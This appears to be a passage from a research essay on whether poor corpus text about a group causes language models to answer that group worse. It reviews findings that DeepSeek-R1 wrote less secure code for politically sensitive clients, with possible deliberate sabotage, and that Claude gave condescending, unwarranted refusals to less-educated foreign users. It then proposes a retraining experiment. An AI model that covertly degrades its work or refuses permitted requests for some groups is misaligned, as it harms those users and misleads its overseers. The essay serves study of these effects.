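Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of post-training data can override a tendency learned from documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about a fictional charter for assigning trading crews to jobs, during a stage between pretraining and post-training called *midtraining*. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and cost later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when just 164 of the fine-tuning examples favored the cheapest crew over the charter.

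Whether premise 3 holds may therefore depend heavily on how often post-training data includes good answers to requests that mention A. Even a small share of such examples might be enough to remove a tendency to answer those requests worse. If the data almost never mentions A, it resembles the ambiguous assignments, because it shows the model how to answer well but not that it should answer equally well for A. Real post-training covers many more tasks than crew assignments, though, so good answers about other groups may carry over to A.

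The effect of midtraining also depends on the post-training method. In tests on another model, midtraining on the charter raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, but also an Anthropic study in which some effects persisted through reinforcement learning.

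Tests of an assistant may also miss effects that remain from pretraining. After the 164 conflicting examples, the GLM model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, although it had mostly stopped following the charter. A model could likewise endorse giving everyone equally good answers and still give some groups worse ones.

Some effects of pretraining text don't appear until later in training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. After identical instruction tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other, including on how often they refused harmful requests. After further training on the same preference data, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that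 had ended pretraining on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the copy that had ended on safety text. A model that gives equal answers for A and B after instruction tuning may therefore give unequal ones after preference training.

The safety text protected refusals only if it came last, and even then the benefit nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens followed trillions of others. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that the timing of safety data in pretraining affected how well its benefits survived later fine-tuning. Most text about a group is scattered throughout the corpus, so it may affect the model less than the same amount of text placed at the end.

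Studies of other tendencies disagree about how much of a base model's behavior remains after post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes the cognitive biases of fine-tuned models mainly to pretraining, with only a small contribution from randomness in training. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models match human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), post-training for reasoning can also increase stereotyping compared with matched instruction-tuned models. A difference between groups in an assistant's answers might therefore not exist in the base model.

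*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one way a tendency could carry over to the assistant. Post-training may build the assistant from characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. If so, the average quality of text about A may be the wrong thing to measure. An assistant presumably resembles a knowledgeable, patient writer more than an angry forum poster, so it would inherit a tendency to give A worse answers only if writers of that kind also write worse text about A.

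### From a mention to an audience

Premise 3 also requires that what a model learns from text about a group carries over to text written for that group, and none of these experiments tests this. In most documents that mention a group, the group is the topic, but in a request to explain compound interest to a student from A, the group is the audience. Text written for A may be much better or worse than text about A.

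Models seem sensitive to where a name appears as well as to the name itself. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the reliable string made a difference only when the person's name came last in the definition. Whatever a model learns from sentences about A may therefore not apply when A appears in a request as the reader. The request is also for an explanation, in the format of a conversation with an assistant, and post-training has taught the model to respond to that format with a clear and helpful answer.

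### From prose to code and advice

The claim also covers requests for code, such as a booking page for a charity that serves group A. Few programs in a corpus are likely to mention the group, so the model would have to apply a pattern learned from news and forum posts to code. Doing so would not help it predict the code, because low-quality posts about A are weak evidence of the quality of code for a booking page. Karvonen's models learned about quality in chess from chess games, and those of Korbak and colleagues learned about quality in code from code.

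Tice and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, including on other kinds of tasks. But that change in behavior is general, whereas the claim about groups requires one that occurs only when the request mentions A.

Baines and colleagues found that tendencies learned from documents spread only partly to behavior that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two, which had appeared only in midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. In a test with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models less likely to follow the rules that had appeared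 only in the documents.

A group's name is more likely to affect the answer when the user asks for advice. A reply about careers or health can draw on what the model has learned about the group, so stereotypes and false statements in the corpus could directly affect what it says. But some differences are appropriate. For example, a deaf traveler may need to know which stations have visual announcements, so an answer that includes this is better for that traveler.

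## Observed differences in answer quality and their competing explanations

Premise 4 requires that if an existing model gives worse answers when a request mentions group A, the corpus accounts for a stated share of the difference. The studies below measure such differences, but none traces one to a corpus.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and changed only the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. It always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and sometimes went on to name a kind of client, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based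 in Taiwan".

The published list of 121 settings is consistent with 12 kinds of client combined with 9 places or groups (both counts include "none"), plus 13 specific organizations. Each model answered every prompt five times, so each gave 250 answers per setting and 30,250 in total. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

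The Washington Post described results from CrowdStrike two months before CrowdStrike published its own report. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post's figures, including three that CrowdStrike's report leaves out.

| Client named in the system prompt | Answers with security flaws | Account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Washington Post |
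| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | Washington Post |

R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and 61% of those for the Islamic State. Both accounts include the 45% figure, which suggests that they describe the same data, though neither confirms it.

### How large the difference is

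CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The baseline names no client, so the comparison combines the effects of adding an industrial control system and adding Tibet. Compared with the 22.8% rate for industrial control systems without Tibet, the rise is 4.4 points, or 19%. If the two accounts do share their data, nearly half of the 8.2-point increase is explained by the industrial control system rather than Tibet.

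Chance could explain some of the rest. Treating the 250 answers as independent, the 95% interval for the Tibet setting is

27.2% ± 1.96 × √(0.272 × 0.728 / 250) = 27.2% ± 5.5 points

or about 22% to 33%. This excludes the 19% baseline but includes 22.8%. The setting is also one of 120 that could have differed from the baseline. Even if no modifier had any effect and the true rate were 19% everywhere, the worst of the 120 would typically come out at around 25%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad result, since it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan clients.

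The answers are not independent, because five attempts at the same task tend to share flaws. If half of the variation came from the choice of task, the interval would widen to roughly 18% to 37%. But every setting used the same 50 tasks, so comparing the settings task by task would cancel out differences in difficulty and could detect a smaller effect. CrowdStrike has not published the results needed for that comparison.

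The broader finding is probably more reliable than the headline figure. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code. If that result pools all 12 kinds of client, the estimate for each mention rests on about 3,000 answers, minus refusals, and has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The Islamic State result is also hard to attribute to chance. With three-fifths of the requests refused, about 100 answers would remain, and the confidence interval for 42.1% would be about 32% to 52%.

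Several problems remain that more answers wouldn't fix:

- **The judge.** A person scored 85 answers, and the automated judge was right 91% of the time about which were vulnerable. Equal error rates in every setting would usually make the settings look more alike. An error that depends on the group could create a difference, though, and 85 randomly chosen answers are too few to check for one across 121 settings. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the client's name from the judge.
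- **Refusals.** A refusal produces no code to score. If R1 refused easy tasks for Falun Gong more often than hard ones, the remaining code would look worse even if its quality on each task hadn't changed.
- **The comparison places.** The United States is the only listed place with no obvious political sensitivity in China. Tibet is also a less common home for a software client, so R1 may have reacted to an unusual prompt. Adding or moving a phrase can matter by itself. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular parts of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code.

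CrowdStrike made one comparison with a harmless topic, a football fan club. In this follow-up, it asked R1 for a website for Uyghurs with user accounts and an administrator's page. In the published example, R1's code never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Across repeated attempts, 35% of the sites for Uyghurs hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. CrowdStrike says the fan club sites had much milder flaws, but it gives no rates for them. The Uyghur prompt also contained several sensitive terms at once.

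### Other models and the United States government

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) used the same kind of system prompt on four newer Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly compared a prompt that named no client with one that named a United States federal agency. According to Fox News, naming the agency raised the vulnerability score by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code improved.

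These figures are hard to rely on. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs produced code that the researchers scored, largely because of refusals. Across five models and 27 settings, each combination had an average of fewer than eight scored runs, and the report gives no margins of error. The test included harmless clients, such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer, which CrowdStrike's main test lacked, but the published charts leave them out.

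The report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the American government, is also inconsistent on refusals. Booz Allen paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia and says the Chinese models refused the first and accepted the second "in all cases". But its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80% for those models. Booz Allen recommends banning the models from government use.

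Four Chinese developers work under the same laws, yet the change for a federal agency ranged from none to 130% across their models. Poor text about the group is also an unlikely reason for Qwen's result, because there is no obvious shortage of well-written English text about American agencies. For DeepSeek, the evidence points the other way, since Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays the Washington Post's report that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients.

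### User biographies and exam questions

Non-Chinese models also give some groups worse answers, including on tasks other than coding. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 1,000 on science from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all of which are now old models.

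One experiment used biographies from the United States and Iran. Within each country, the more and less educated versions had similar wording and identical hobbies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting refusals as incorrect.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
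| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's drop on SciQ for the less educated Iranian is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 shows no significant difference in this comparison, although it did worse for less educated users in some of the other experiments. Llama 3's SciQ score fell by 21 points for the educated American, more than for the educated Iranian or the less educated American, which means much of the loss comes from adding any biography at all. A prompt without a biography is therefore a poor baseline, and CrowdStrike's 19% baseline has the same weakness.

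The less educated biographies were also caricatures. One, used in a related experiment, is written in the broken English of a Russian villager who fishes and repairs old cars. His grammar is a much stronger cue for the model than his nationality, much as writing style is a stronger cue to quality than a group's name. The differences were smaller with fluent biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students. Claude scored 92.9% on SciQ for an Iranian man and 91.3% for an Iranian woman, compared with 95.2% and 95.0% for Americans. Chinese students got answers of the same quality as Americans did, so being foreign was not enough to lower the score.

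Some of the worse answers clearly did not come from a lack of knowledge. Averaged over both tests, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. It declined to tell an Iranian user how nuclear power plants work, though it answered the same question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users. Some replies imitated the user's broken English.

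Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training data may contain prejudice against people who speak English as a second language. During post-training, raters may also prefer answers that confirm their own beliefs, which would teach a model to tell less informed users what they expect to hear. The imitation looks like ordinary next-token prediction, since broken English usually continues as broken English. The refusals look more like a result of post-training, where assistants learn to decline politely. The study can't separate these causes, and none of the three developers has published its training corpus.

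### Four explanations

For R1, the discussion has centered on four possible causes, each of which makes different predictions.

| Explanation | How the difference would arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining associations | The corpus contains worse text about the group, or worse code connected with it | The base model already writes worse code for the group, and so do models from other developers with similar corpora. Groups with no political importance can be affected too |
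| Deliberate instruction | The developer trains the model to give some groups flawed code | The base model doesn't do it. The affected groups match a political list, and the flaws are ones an attacker could use |
| Side effect of post-training | Training the model to follow a political line also attaches something negative to certain names | The base model doesn't do it. Answers unrelated to code get worse too, and post-training without the political material removes the effect |
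| Inference about the requester | The model decides that the client is dangerous or disreputable and helps less | The effect follows the group's reputation, and evidence that the client is harmless reduces it |

One pretraining explanation in the Washington Post's account is that programs from Tibet or Xinjiang are of lower quality or come from less experienced developers. This is the closest published counterpart to the causal claim about corpus quality. It requires R1 to have connected code with Tibet, but few programs mention where their users are. R1 could more easily have learned negative statements about Tibet or Falun Gong. A carefully edited newspaper attack on Falun Gong is hostile but not low in quality, so if such text affected R1's answers, the effect would come from the corpus but would not support the claim about corpus quality.

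**Deliberate instruction** has some support from Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and from R1's refusals. CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The flaws don't look like careful sabotage. In CrowdStrike's example of a PayPal program for a Tibetan bank, R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the code, but it also wrote PHP that would not run, which the customer would notice at once. The most affected group was the Islamic State, an enemy of most governments, so the result is little evidence of Beijing's wishes. Sabotage is still possible, because a developer who wanted to avoid detection might settle for a small increase in ordinary mistakes.

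CrowdStrike itself suggests **a side effect of post-training**, and cites research on *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code. CrowdStrike proposes a similar effect in the opposite direction, in which DeepSeek trained R1 to take the Chinese government's side on political questions, R1 came to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with something negative, and the association then spread to code. The analogy is loose because experiments on emergent misalignment train a model on examples of harmful behavior, while political training presumably consists of refusals and favorable descriptions of China. Nobody has shown that political training of this kind makes code less secure.

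**An inference about the requester** is the simplest explanation for the Islamic State result, since R1 could treat that group unfavorably without following a political line. This explanation also fits R1's reasoning on some of the requests it refused, which called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and questioned whether helping would break R1's rules. In many of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike shows no such reasoning for the flawed code, where it would be more relevant evidence. Booz Allen describes one relevant case, in which MiniMax M2.5 restated a rule against military work but still wrote air-defense software, and the code called six software packages that don't exist. A single case can't show that the rule caused the errors.

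These explanations overlap, because a model that gives worse answers due to a client's reputation must have learned that reputation from the corpus or from post-training. An effect may also have different causes for different groups. For example, R1 may treat the Islamic State as dangerous and Tibet as politically sensitive.

### What related models reveal

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers, a method called *distillation*. The smaller model showed largely the same differences as R1, and they were often more extreme.

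This counts against the simplest pretraining explanation, because Meta's Llama never trained on DeepSeek's pretraining corpus, so that corpus cannot have affected it directly. But Llama could have learned the effect indirectly from R1's answers, if R1 had learned from its corpus to write worse code for Tibetan clients and the distillation data included such code or other signs of the same bias. The same data could equally have passed on deliberate sabotage, a side effect of political training, or a habit of judging the client.

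Llama might also have had the tendency before distillation. Large web corpora resemble one another, and Kandpal and colleagues found that facts common in one are usually common in others, so Meta's corpus could contain the same poor text as DeepSeek's. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the original Llama would test this. If its answers differed between groups, that would point to Meta's own training, while no difference would mean that distillation introduced the tendency. One of the two Western models in CrowdStrike's report is an unnamed 70-billion-parameter model, possibly the original Llama, but the report gives its results only for prompts without trigger words.

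Distillation doesn't always pass on political behavior. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test in which the company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT had designed its model for financial work, so its training data may have contained little about Uyghurs. The behavior a distilled model inherits probably depends on which answers its developer chose, and DeepSeek has not published the ones it used for Llama.

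Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to its training, somewhat supports explanations based on post-training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored them significantly less often. Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected the prompts based on R1's behavior, not V3's. V3 had also been post-trained, so the comparison is between two assistants, and it measures censorship rather than code quality.

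Models called R1 don't always behave the same way. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a set of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not. On sensitive American topics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. These results are hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's conclusion that R1's censorship is built into its weights, unless Amazon's version or its settings differ. Anyone who repeats the coding test would need to keep the exact weights and system prompt constant.

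### Why the cause remains undecided

DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training text, so researchers can't test premise 1, that the corpus contains worse text about Tibet than about comparable places. They also can't trace R1's insecure code to training documents, or see what post-training taught it about Tibet or those places.

DeepSeek has released the base model from which it trained R1, so researchers could have it complete programs that are identical except for the client named in the opening comment. If the base model's code were equally secure for every client, the difference in R1's code would more likely come from post-training. This result would not be conclusive, because the effects of pretraining text sometimes appear only after later training. If the base model did write worse code for Tibetan clients, the pretraining corpus would be the likely source, but the reason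 could be poor writing about Tibet, hostile writing about it, or too little writing about it.

For the same reason, researchers cannot estimate the share of the answer quality gap that premise 4 requires. Poor text about Tibet might account for anywhere from none to all of the 4.4-point gap between a Tibetan control system and an unspecified one. To narrow that range, researchers need a corpus they can edit and a model they can retrain on it.

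## An experiment that could establish the causal claim

Researchers could test the claim by swapping group names between well-written and badly written documents, retraining an open model on the altered text, and checking whether its answers change. Swapping only the names keeps the amount of good and bad writing and the frequency of each name the same. The only intended change is which group appears in the good writing. The proposal below combines parts of several published studies.

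### The procedure

The experiment needs a model whose training text is public and in a known order. It also needs checkpoints that include the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how much to adjust each parameter. OLMo 2 meets these requirements, and Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, released software for changing its training data partway through. The steps would be:

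1. Measure the answer quality gap between groups A and B. Give the base checkpoint the opening of a document to continue, such as a guide to compound interest for students from A. Then post-train a copy and give it ordinary requests.
2. Find the documents that mention A or B in the batches that follow this checkpoint.
3. Match these documents by topic, genre, length and number of mentions. Have people rate their quality with the group's name hidden.
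4. Exchange the names between matched documents of different quality.
5. Retrain from the checkpoint on the altered text.
6. Give every retrained model the same post-training.
7. Grade the answers without showing the graders which group the request mentioned.

If the researchers try many pairs of groups and keep the one with the largest gap, part of that gap will be due to chance, so they should measure it again on new prompts before retraining a model.

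For step 4, suppose 100 travel articles mention A and 100 mention B. Each exchange moves A's name from a badly written article to a well-written one, and B's name the other way.

| Version of the corpus | Articles about A (bad / good) | Articles about B (bad / good) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Equalized, after 10 exchanges | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Fully exchanged, after 60 exchanges | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |

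The equalized version shows how much of the gap in answer quality would disappear if the text about both groups were equally good. This is the share needed for premise 4, but it may be too small to detect. Full exchange changes the difference in text quality six times as much as equalizing does. If full exchange had no effect on the answers, equalizing the corpus would be unlikely to help.

Exchanging names takes more than a search and replace. When Nadkarni and colleagues changed the gender of pronouns, they needed a grammatical parser to tell whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". Names of groups have adjectives, plurals and related place names that must be exchanged too. Each name and its replacement should also have the same number of tokens, or the rest of the training sequence will shift.

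Automated security tests can grade the code. For prose answers, software can replace both groups' names with the same placeholder before grading. Other details might still reveal the group, so a separate judge should try to guess it from the masked answers. If the judge is right much more than half the time, the graders could probably guess it too. A good answer to each request should also be the same for both groups, so the experiment could include a request to explain compound interest but not one to plan a trip for a deaf traveler.

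### Control arms

An *arm* is one version of the experiment. Besides the equalized and fully exchanged corpora, the proposal has three control arms.

One arm of the experiment retrains the model on the unaltered text with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix random choices in training, such as the order of the documents. These runs show how much the gap varies when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this the control condition for any comparison of training methods. In its fine-tuning experiments, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that studies usually report.

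Another arm changes how often A appears but not the quality of the text about it. The researchers would replace other groups' names with A's until A appears twice as often, choosing documents with the same mix of good and bad writing as those that already mention A. If the gap narrows, the model may simply have seen too little text about A.

The last control arm exchanges A and B between documents of *equal* quality. This creates the same kinds of errors as the main exchange without changing the quality of the text about either group.

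All five arms would also contain invented group names, some attached only to good text and others only to bad text. A coin toss in each run would decide which names go with good text and which with bad, so that a name's sound couldn't explain the result. The model has no earlier associations with these names, so they offer the clearest test of whether it can learn to associate a name with text quality. There is some precedent for adding invented names. Bordt and Pawelczyk added text about fictional entities to the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the model later answered 25% of factual questions about them correctly.

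Bordt and Pawelczyk ran that test and nine other experiments in a single training run, changing 1.8% of the data in total. Combining experiments saves a lot of computation, but one might affect the results of another. To check, they briefly trained a checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant interactions among their experiments. The method did detect a connection between two science tests, where training on the answers to the easier one raised accuracy on the harder one by 6.2 points.

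They warn that experiments on similar behaviors may interfere with each other. That is a risk here because both the invented names and the exchange between A and B could teach the model to treat group names as signs of quality. The researchers should run the same check before combining the experiments.

### What each pattern of results would show

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Raters find no difference in quality between comparable documents about A and B | Premise 1 is false for these groups |
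| The base model writes equally well after an invented name from good text and one from bad text | Premise 2 is doubtful, at least for a model of this size |
| The invented names have an effect, but fully exchanging A and B does not | The model can learn from a name, but what it already learned about A and B may outweigh the new text |
| The base model's gap changes, but the assistant's does not | Premise 3 fails for this kind of post-training |
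| More text about A narrows the gap, but better text does not | The gap comes from the quantity of text about A |
| Exchanging names between documents of equal quality has the same effect as the main exchange | The effect comes from the exchange itself, perhaps from the errors it creates |
| Equalizing the corpus narrows the assistant's gap by a fifth, and the control exchange has no effect | The corpus quality gap accounts for about a fifth of the answer quality gap |

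Premise 3 can fail either because post-training removes the tendency or because the model writes worse text *about* A but not *for* A. The experiment should therefore have the base checkpoint continue both documents about A and documents written for A. If its text changes only when A is the topic, the tendency does not extend to the requests that the claim concerns.

If equalizing the corpus has no detectable effect, the researchers should report the largest share their data can't rule out. An upper limit of 5% would nearly settle the question for this model, but 80% would leave it open.

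### How many answers to collect

CrowdStrike's rates of insecure code, 19% with no client named and 27.2% for a Tibetan control system, give a sense of the sample needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

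= 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082<sup>2</sup> ≈ 411 independent answers.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same task, the number of answers required grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, from 411 to about 1,230, collected from 247 tasks. With one answer per task, 411 answers from 411 tasks would be enough, so adding tasks helps more than repeating them.

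A test the size of CrowdStrike's, with five answers to each of 50 tasks, would detect a true difference of 8.2 points about 59% of the time if the answers were independent, and about 24% of the time if their correlation were 0.5.

The figure of 1,230 is conservative because it does not account for the benefit of comparing the groups' answers task by task. If the group's name made the same difference in every task, about 206 answers per condition would be enough.

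But the proposed experiment has to detect a change in a gap, which is harder than comparing two rates because it depends on four, one for each group before and after the exchange. If equalizing the corpus removed the entire 8.2-point gap, detecting the change would take about 770 independent answers for each of the four rates. If it removed half the gap, that number would rise to about 3,200. The starting gap may also be smaller than 8.2 points. Just detecting the 4.4-point gap between a Tibetan control system and an unspecified one, without measuring any change in it, would take about 1,520 independent answers per condition.

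### Why one training run isn't enough

Suppose researchers train one model on the original text and another on the altered text, then collect a million answers from each. They would know very precisely how these two models differ, but not whether the altered text caused the difference, because two models trained on the same text with different seeds would also differ. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a single model from the training procedure that produced it. A claim about training is about the procedure, so the sample size is the number of training runs, not the number of answers.

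With R runs per arm and n answers from each, the uncertainty in an arm's average gap is roughly

variance = σ<sub>run</sub><sup>2</sup> / R + σ<sub>answer</sub><sup>2</sup> / (Rn)

where σ<sub>run</sub> is how much the true gap varies between runs, and σ<sub>answer</sub> reflects the variation between answers. Collecting more answers per run reduces only the second term.

A measure like this could vary widely between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied such variation by training Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers whose loss had spiked during training. Models that differed only in seed agreed only moderately on individual answers. Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute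 to unreliable tests. A test of the gap between A and B could be just as unreliable, and the unaltered runs would show whether it is.

Suppose the measured gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points. Detecting a change of 8.2 points would take about four runs per arm, and detecting a change of 4.1 points would take about ten. A test that considers only the direction of the change needs at least six pairs of runs to reach the 5% level, because five pairs that all agree give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.0625. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studied a different kind of model, faced this limit with five seeds.

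The researchers can reduce noise by pairing each altered run with an unaltered one that has the same starting checkpoint and document order. They can then analyze the pairs with the *Multi-Bootstrap*, a method proposed by Sellam and colleagues. It repeatedly draws random samples of seeds and test questions, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between altered and unaltered runs each time. The spread of the results reflects the uncertainty from both the seeds and the questions.

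Runs that start from one checkpoint can differ in document order but not in their random initial parameter values. Document order alone may produce most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small models from scratch for each setting. The standard deviation of their loss was 0.0072 when only the order changed and 0.0082 when the initial values changed too. Runs that branch off late in training probably vary less, because they share most of their history. A result from one checkpoint may also be peculiar to that model, so it would be safer to repeat the experiment on several independently trained models. The ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues trained at each size could be used for this.

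### False facts

Swapping group names can make true sentences false. If a good travel guide says that deaf passengers rely on visual announcements, replacing "deaf" with "blind" makes the sentence absurd. The altered text about blind passengers would be well written but wrong, so the model's answers about them might not improve even if text quality matters.

The exchange between documents of equal quality should create similar errors, so comparing it with the main exchange removes much of this problem. Some of it may remain, because well-written documents probably contain more specific facts, so the two exchanges could create different numbers of errors. Counting the errors in a sample from each arm would show how closely the numbers match.

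Leaving out every document that would become false is a poor solution, because the remaining documents would mostly mention the groups in passing. The claim is about text that gives substantive information about them.

Words other than a group's name can also identify it. Replacing "Tibet" with "Mongolia" in an article that mentions Lhasa leaves the article recognizably about Tibet. Changing the city as well makes the article more consistent but introduces more errors. This is a reason to choose pairs of groups that appear in similar contexts, and another reason to include invented names, since the model has learned nothing about them that the text could contradict.

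### Late changes and small models

Rerunning only the last part of pretraining takes much less compute. However, it could underestimate the effect of the whole corpus because the model has already learned from the original text, or overestimate it because late text may have more influence.

Tice and colleagues tested this with their synthetic documents about AI systems. After post-training, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time. Models trained on such documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, did so 15.2% of the time. Adding good examples late therefore had nearly the same effect as including them throughout. This was not true of bad examples, which made the post-trained assistant worse only when they were added late. A late exchange might overstate the harm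 that bad text about A does in an ordinary corpus.

The invented names are a partial solution, because everything the model knows about them comes from the experiment. The researchers could spread the text about one pair of names across the whole retraining period and put the same amount of text about another pair at the end. This would show how much timing matters within that period.

The experiment could miss an effect if the model is too small. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of their changes to the data generally grew with model size, in models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Finding no effect in a 1-billion-parameter model would therefore be weak evidence that a much larger one would show none. A small model may also answer so badly for both groups that no difference between them can be detected. The researchers should choose tasks on which the model succeeds about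 half the time, and use at least two model sizes to see whether the effect grows.

### Cost and the closest existing study

The experiment would need 50 runs, ten in each of five arms. Biderman and colleagues report how many hours of computation on A100 chips each Pythia model took to train, which gives a rough idea of the compute required. The estimates below assume that compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

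| Retraining | Chip-hours per run | Chip-hours for 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, last 63 billion tokens | About 1,500 (A100) | About 75,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, last 21 billion tokens | About 2,300 (A100) | About 117,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, all 300 billion tokens | 33,500 (A100) | About 1.7 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens (Tice and colleagues) | About 20,000 (H100, a newer chip) | About 1 million |

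Post-training and grading would add to these figures. Training all the models for the Pythia paper, including an earlier version of each, took 544,280 A100-hours. Fifty partial runs of the smaller model would take about a seventh of that total, and 50 complete runs of the larger model would take three times that total.

The cost in the fourth row explains why Tice and colleagues trained each version of the model only once. Their January 2026 study comes close to this proposal but didn't vary the quality of writing. To allow for chance, they averaged over eight versions of each prompt and looked at checkpoints from late in training, which shows how much results vary within a run but not between runs. They also cite evidence that training is stable across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues' results support this more for accuracy than for bias, and a gap between groups is more like a measure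 of bias.

Testing the invented names first would limit the financial risk. Ten runs of the smaller model would take about 15,000 A100-hours, and each could include several pairs of names. If names that appear only in bad text don't make the base model write worse, swapping the names of real groups, which already appear in both good and bad text, is unlikely to have a detectable effect in a model of that size.
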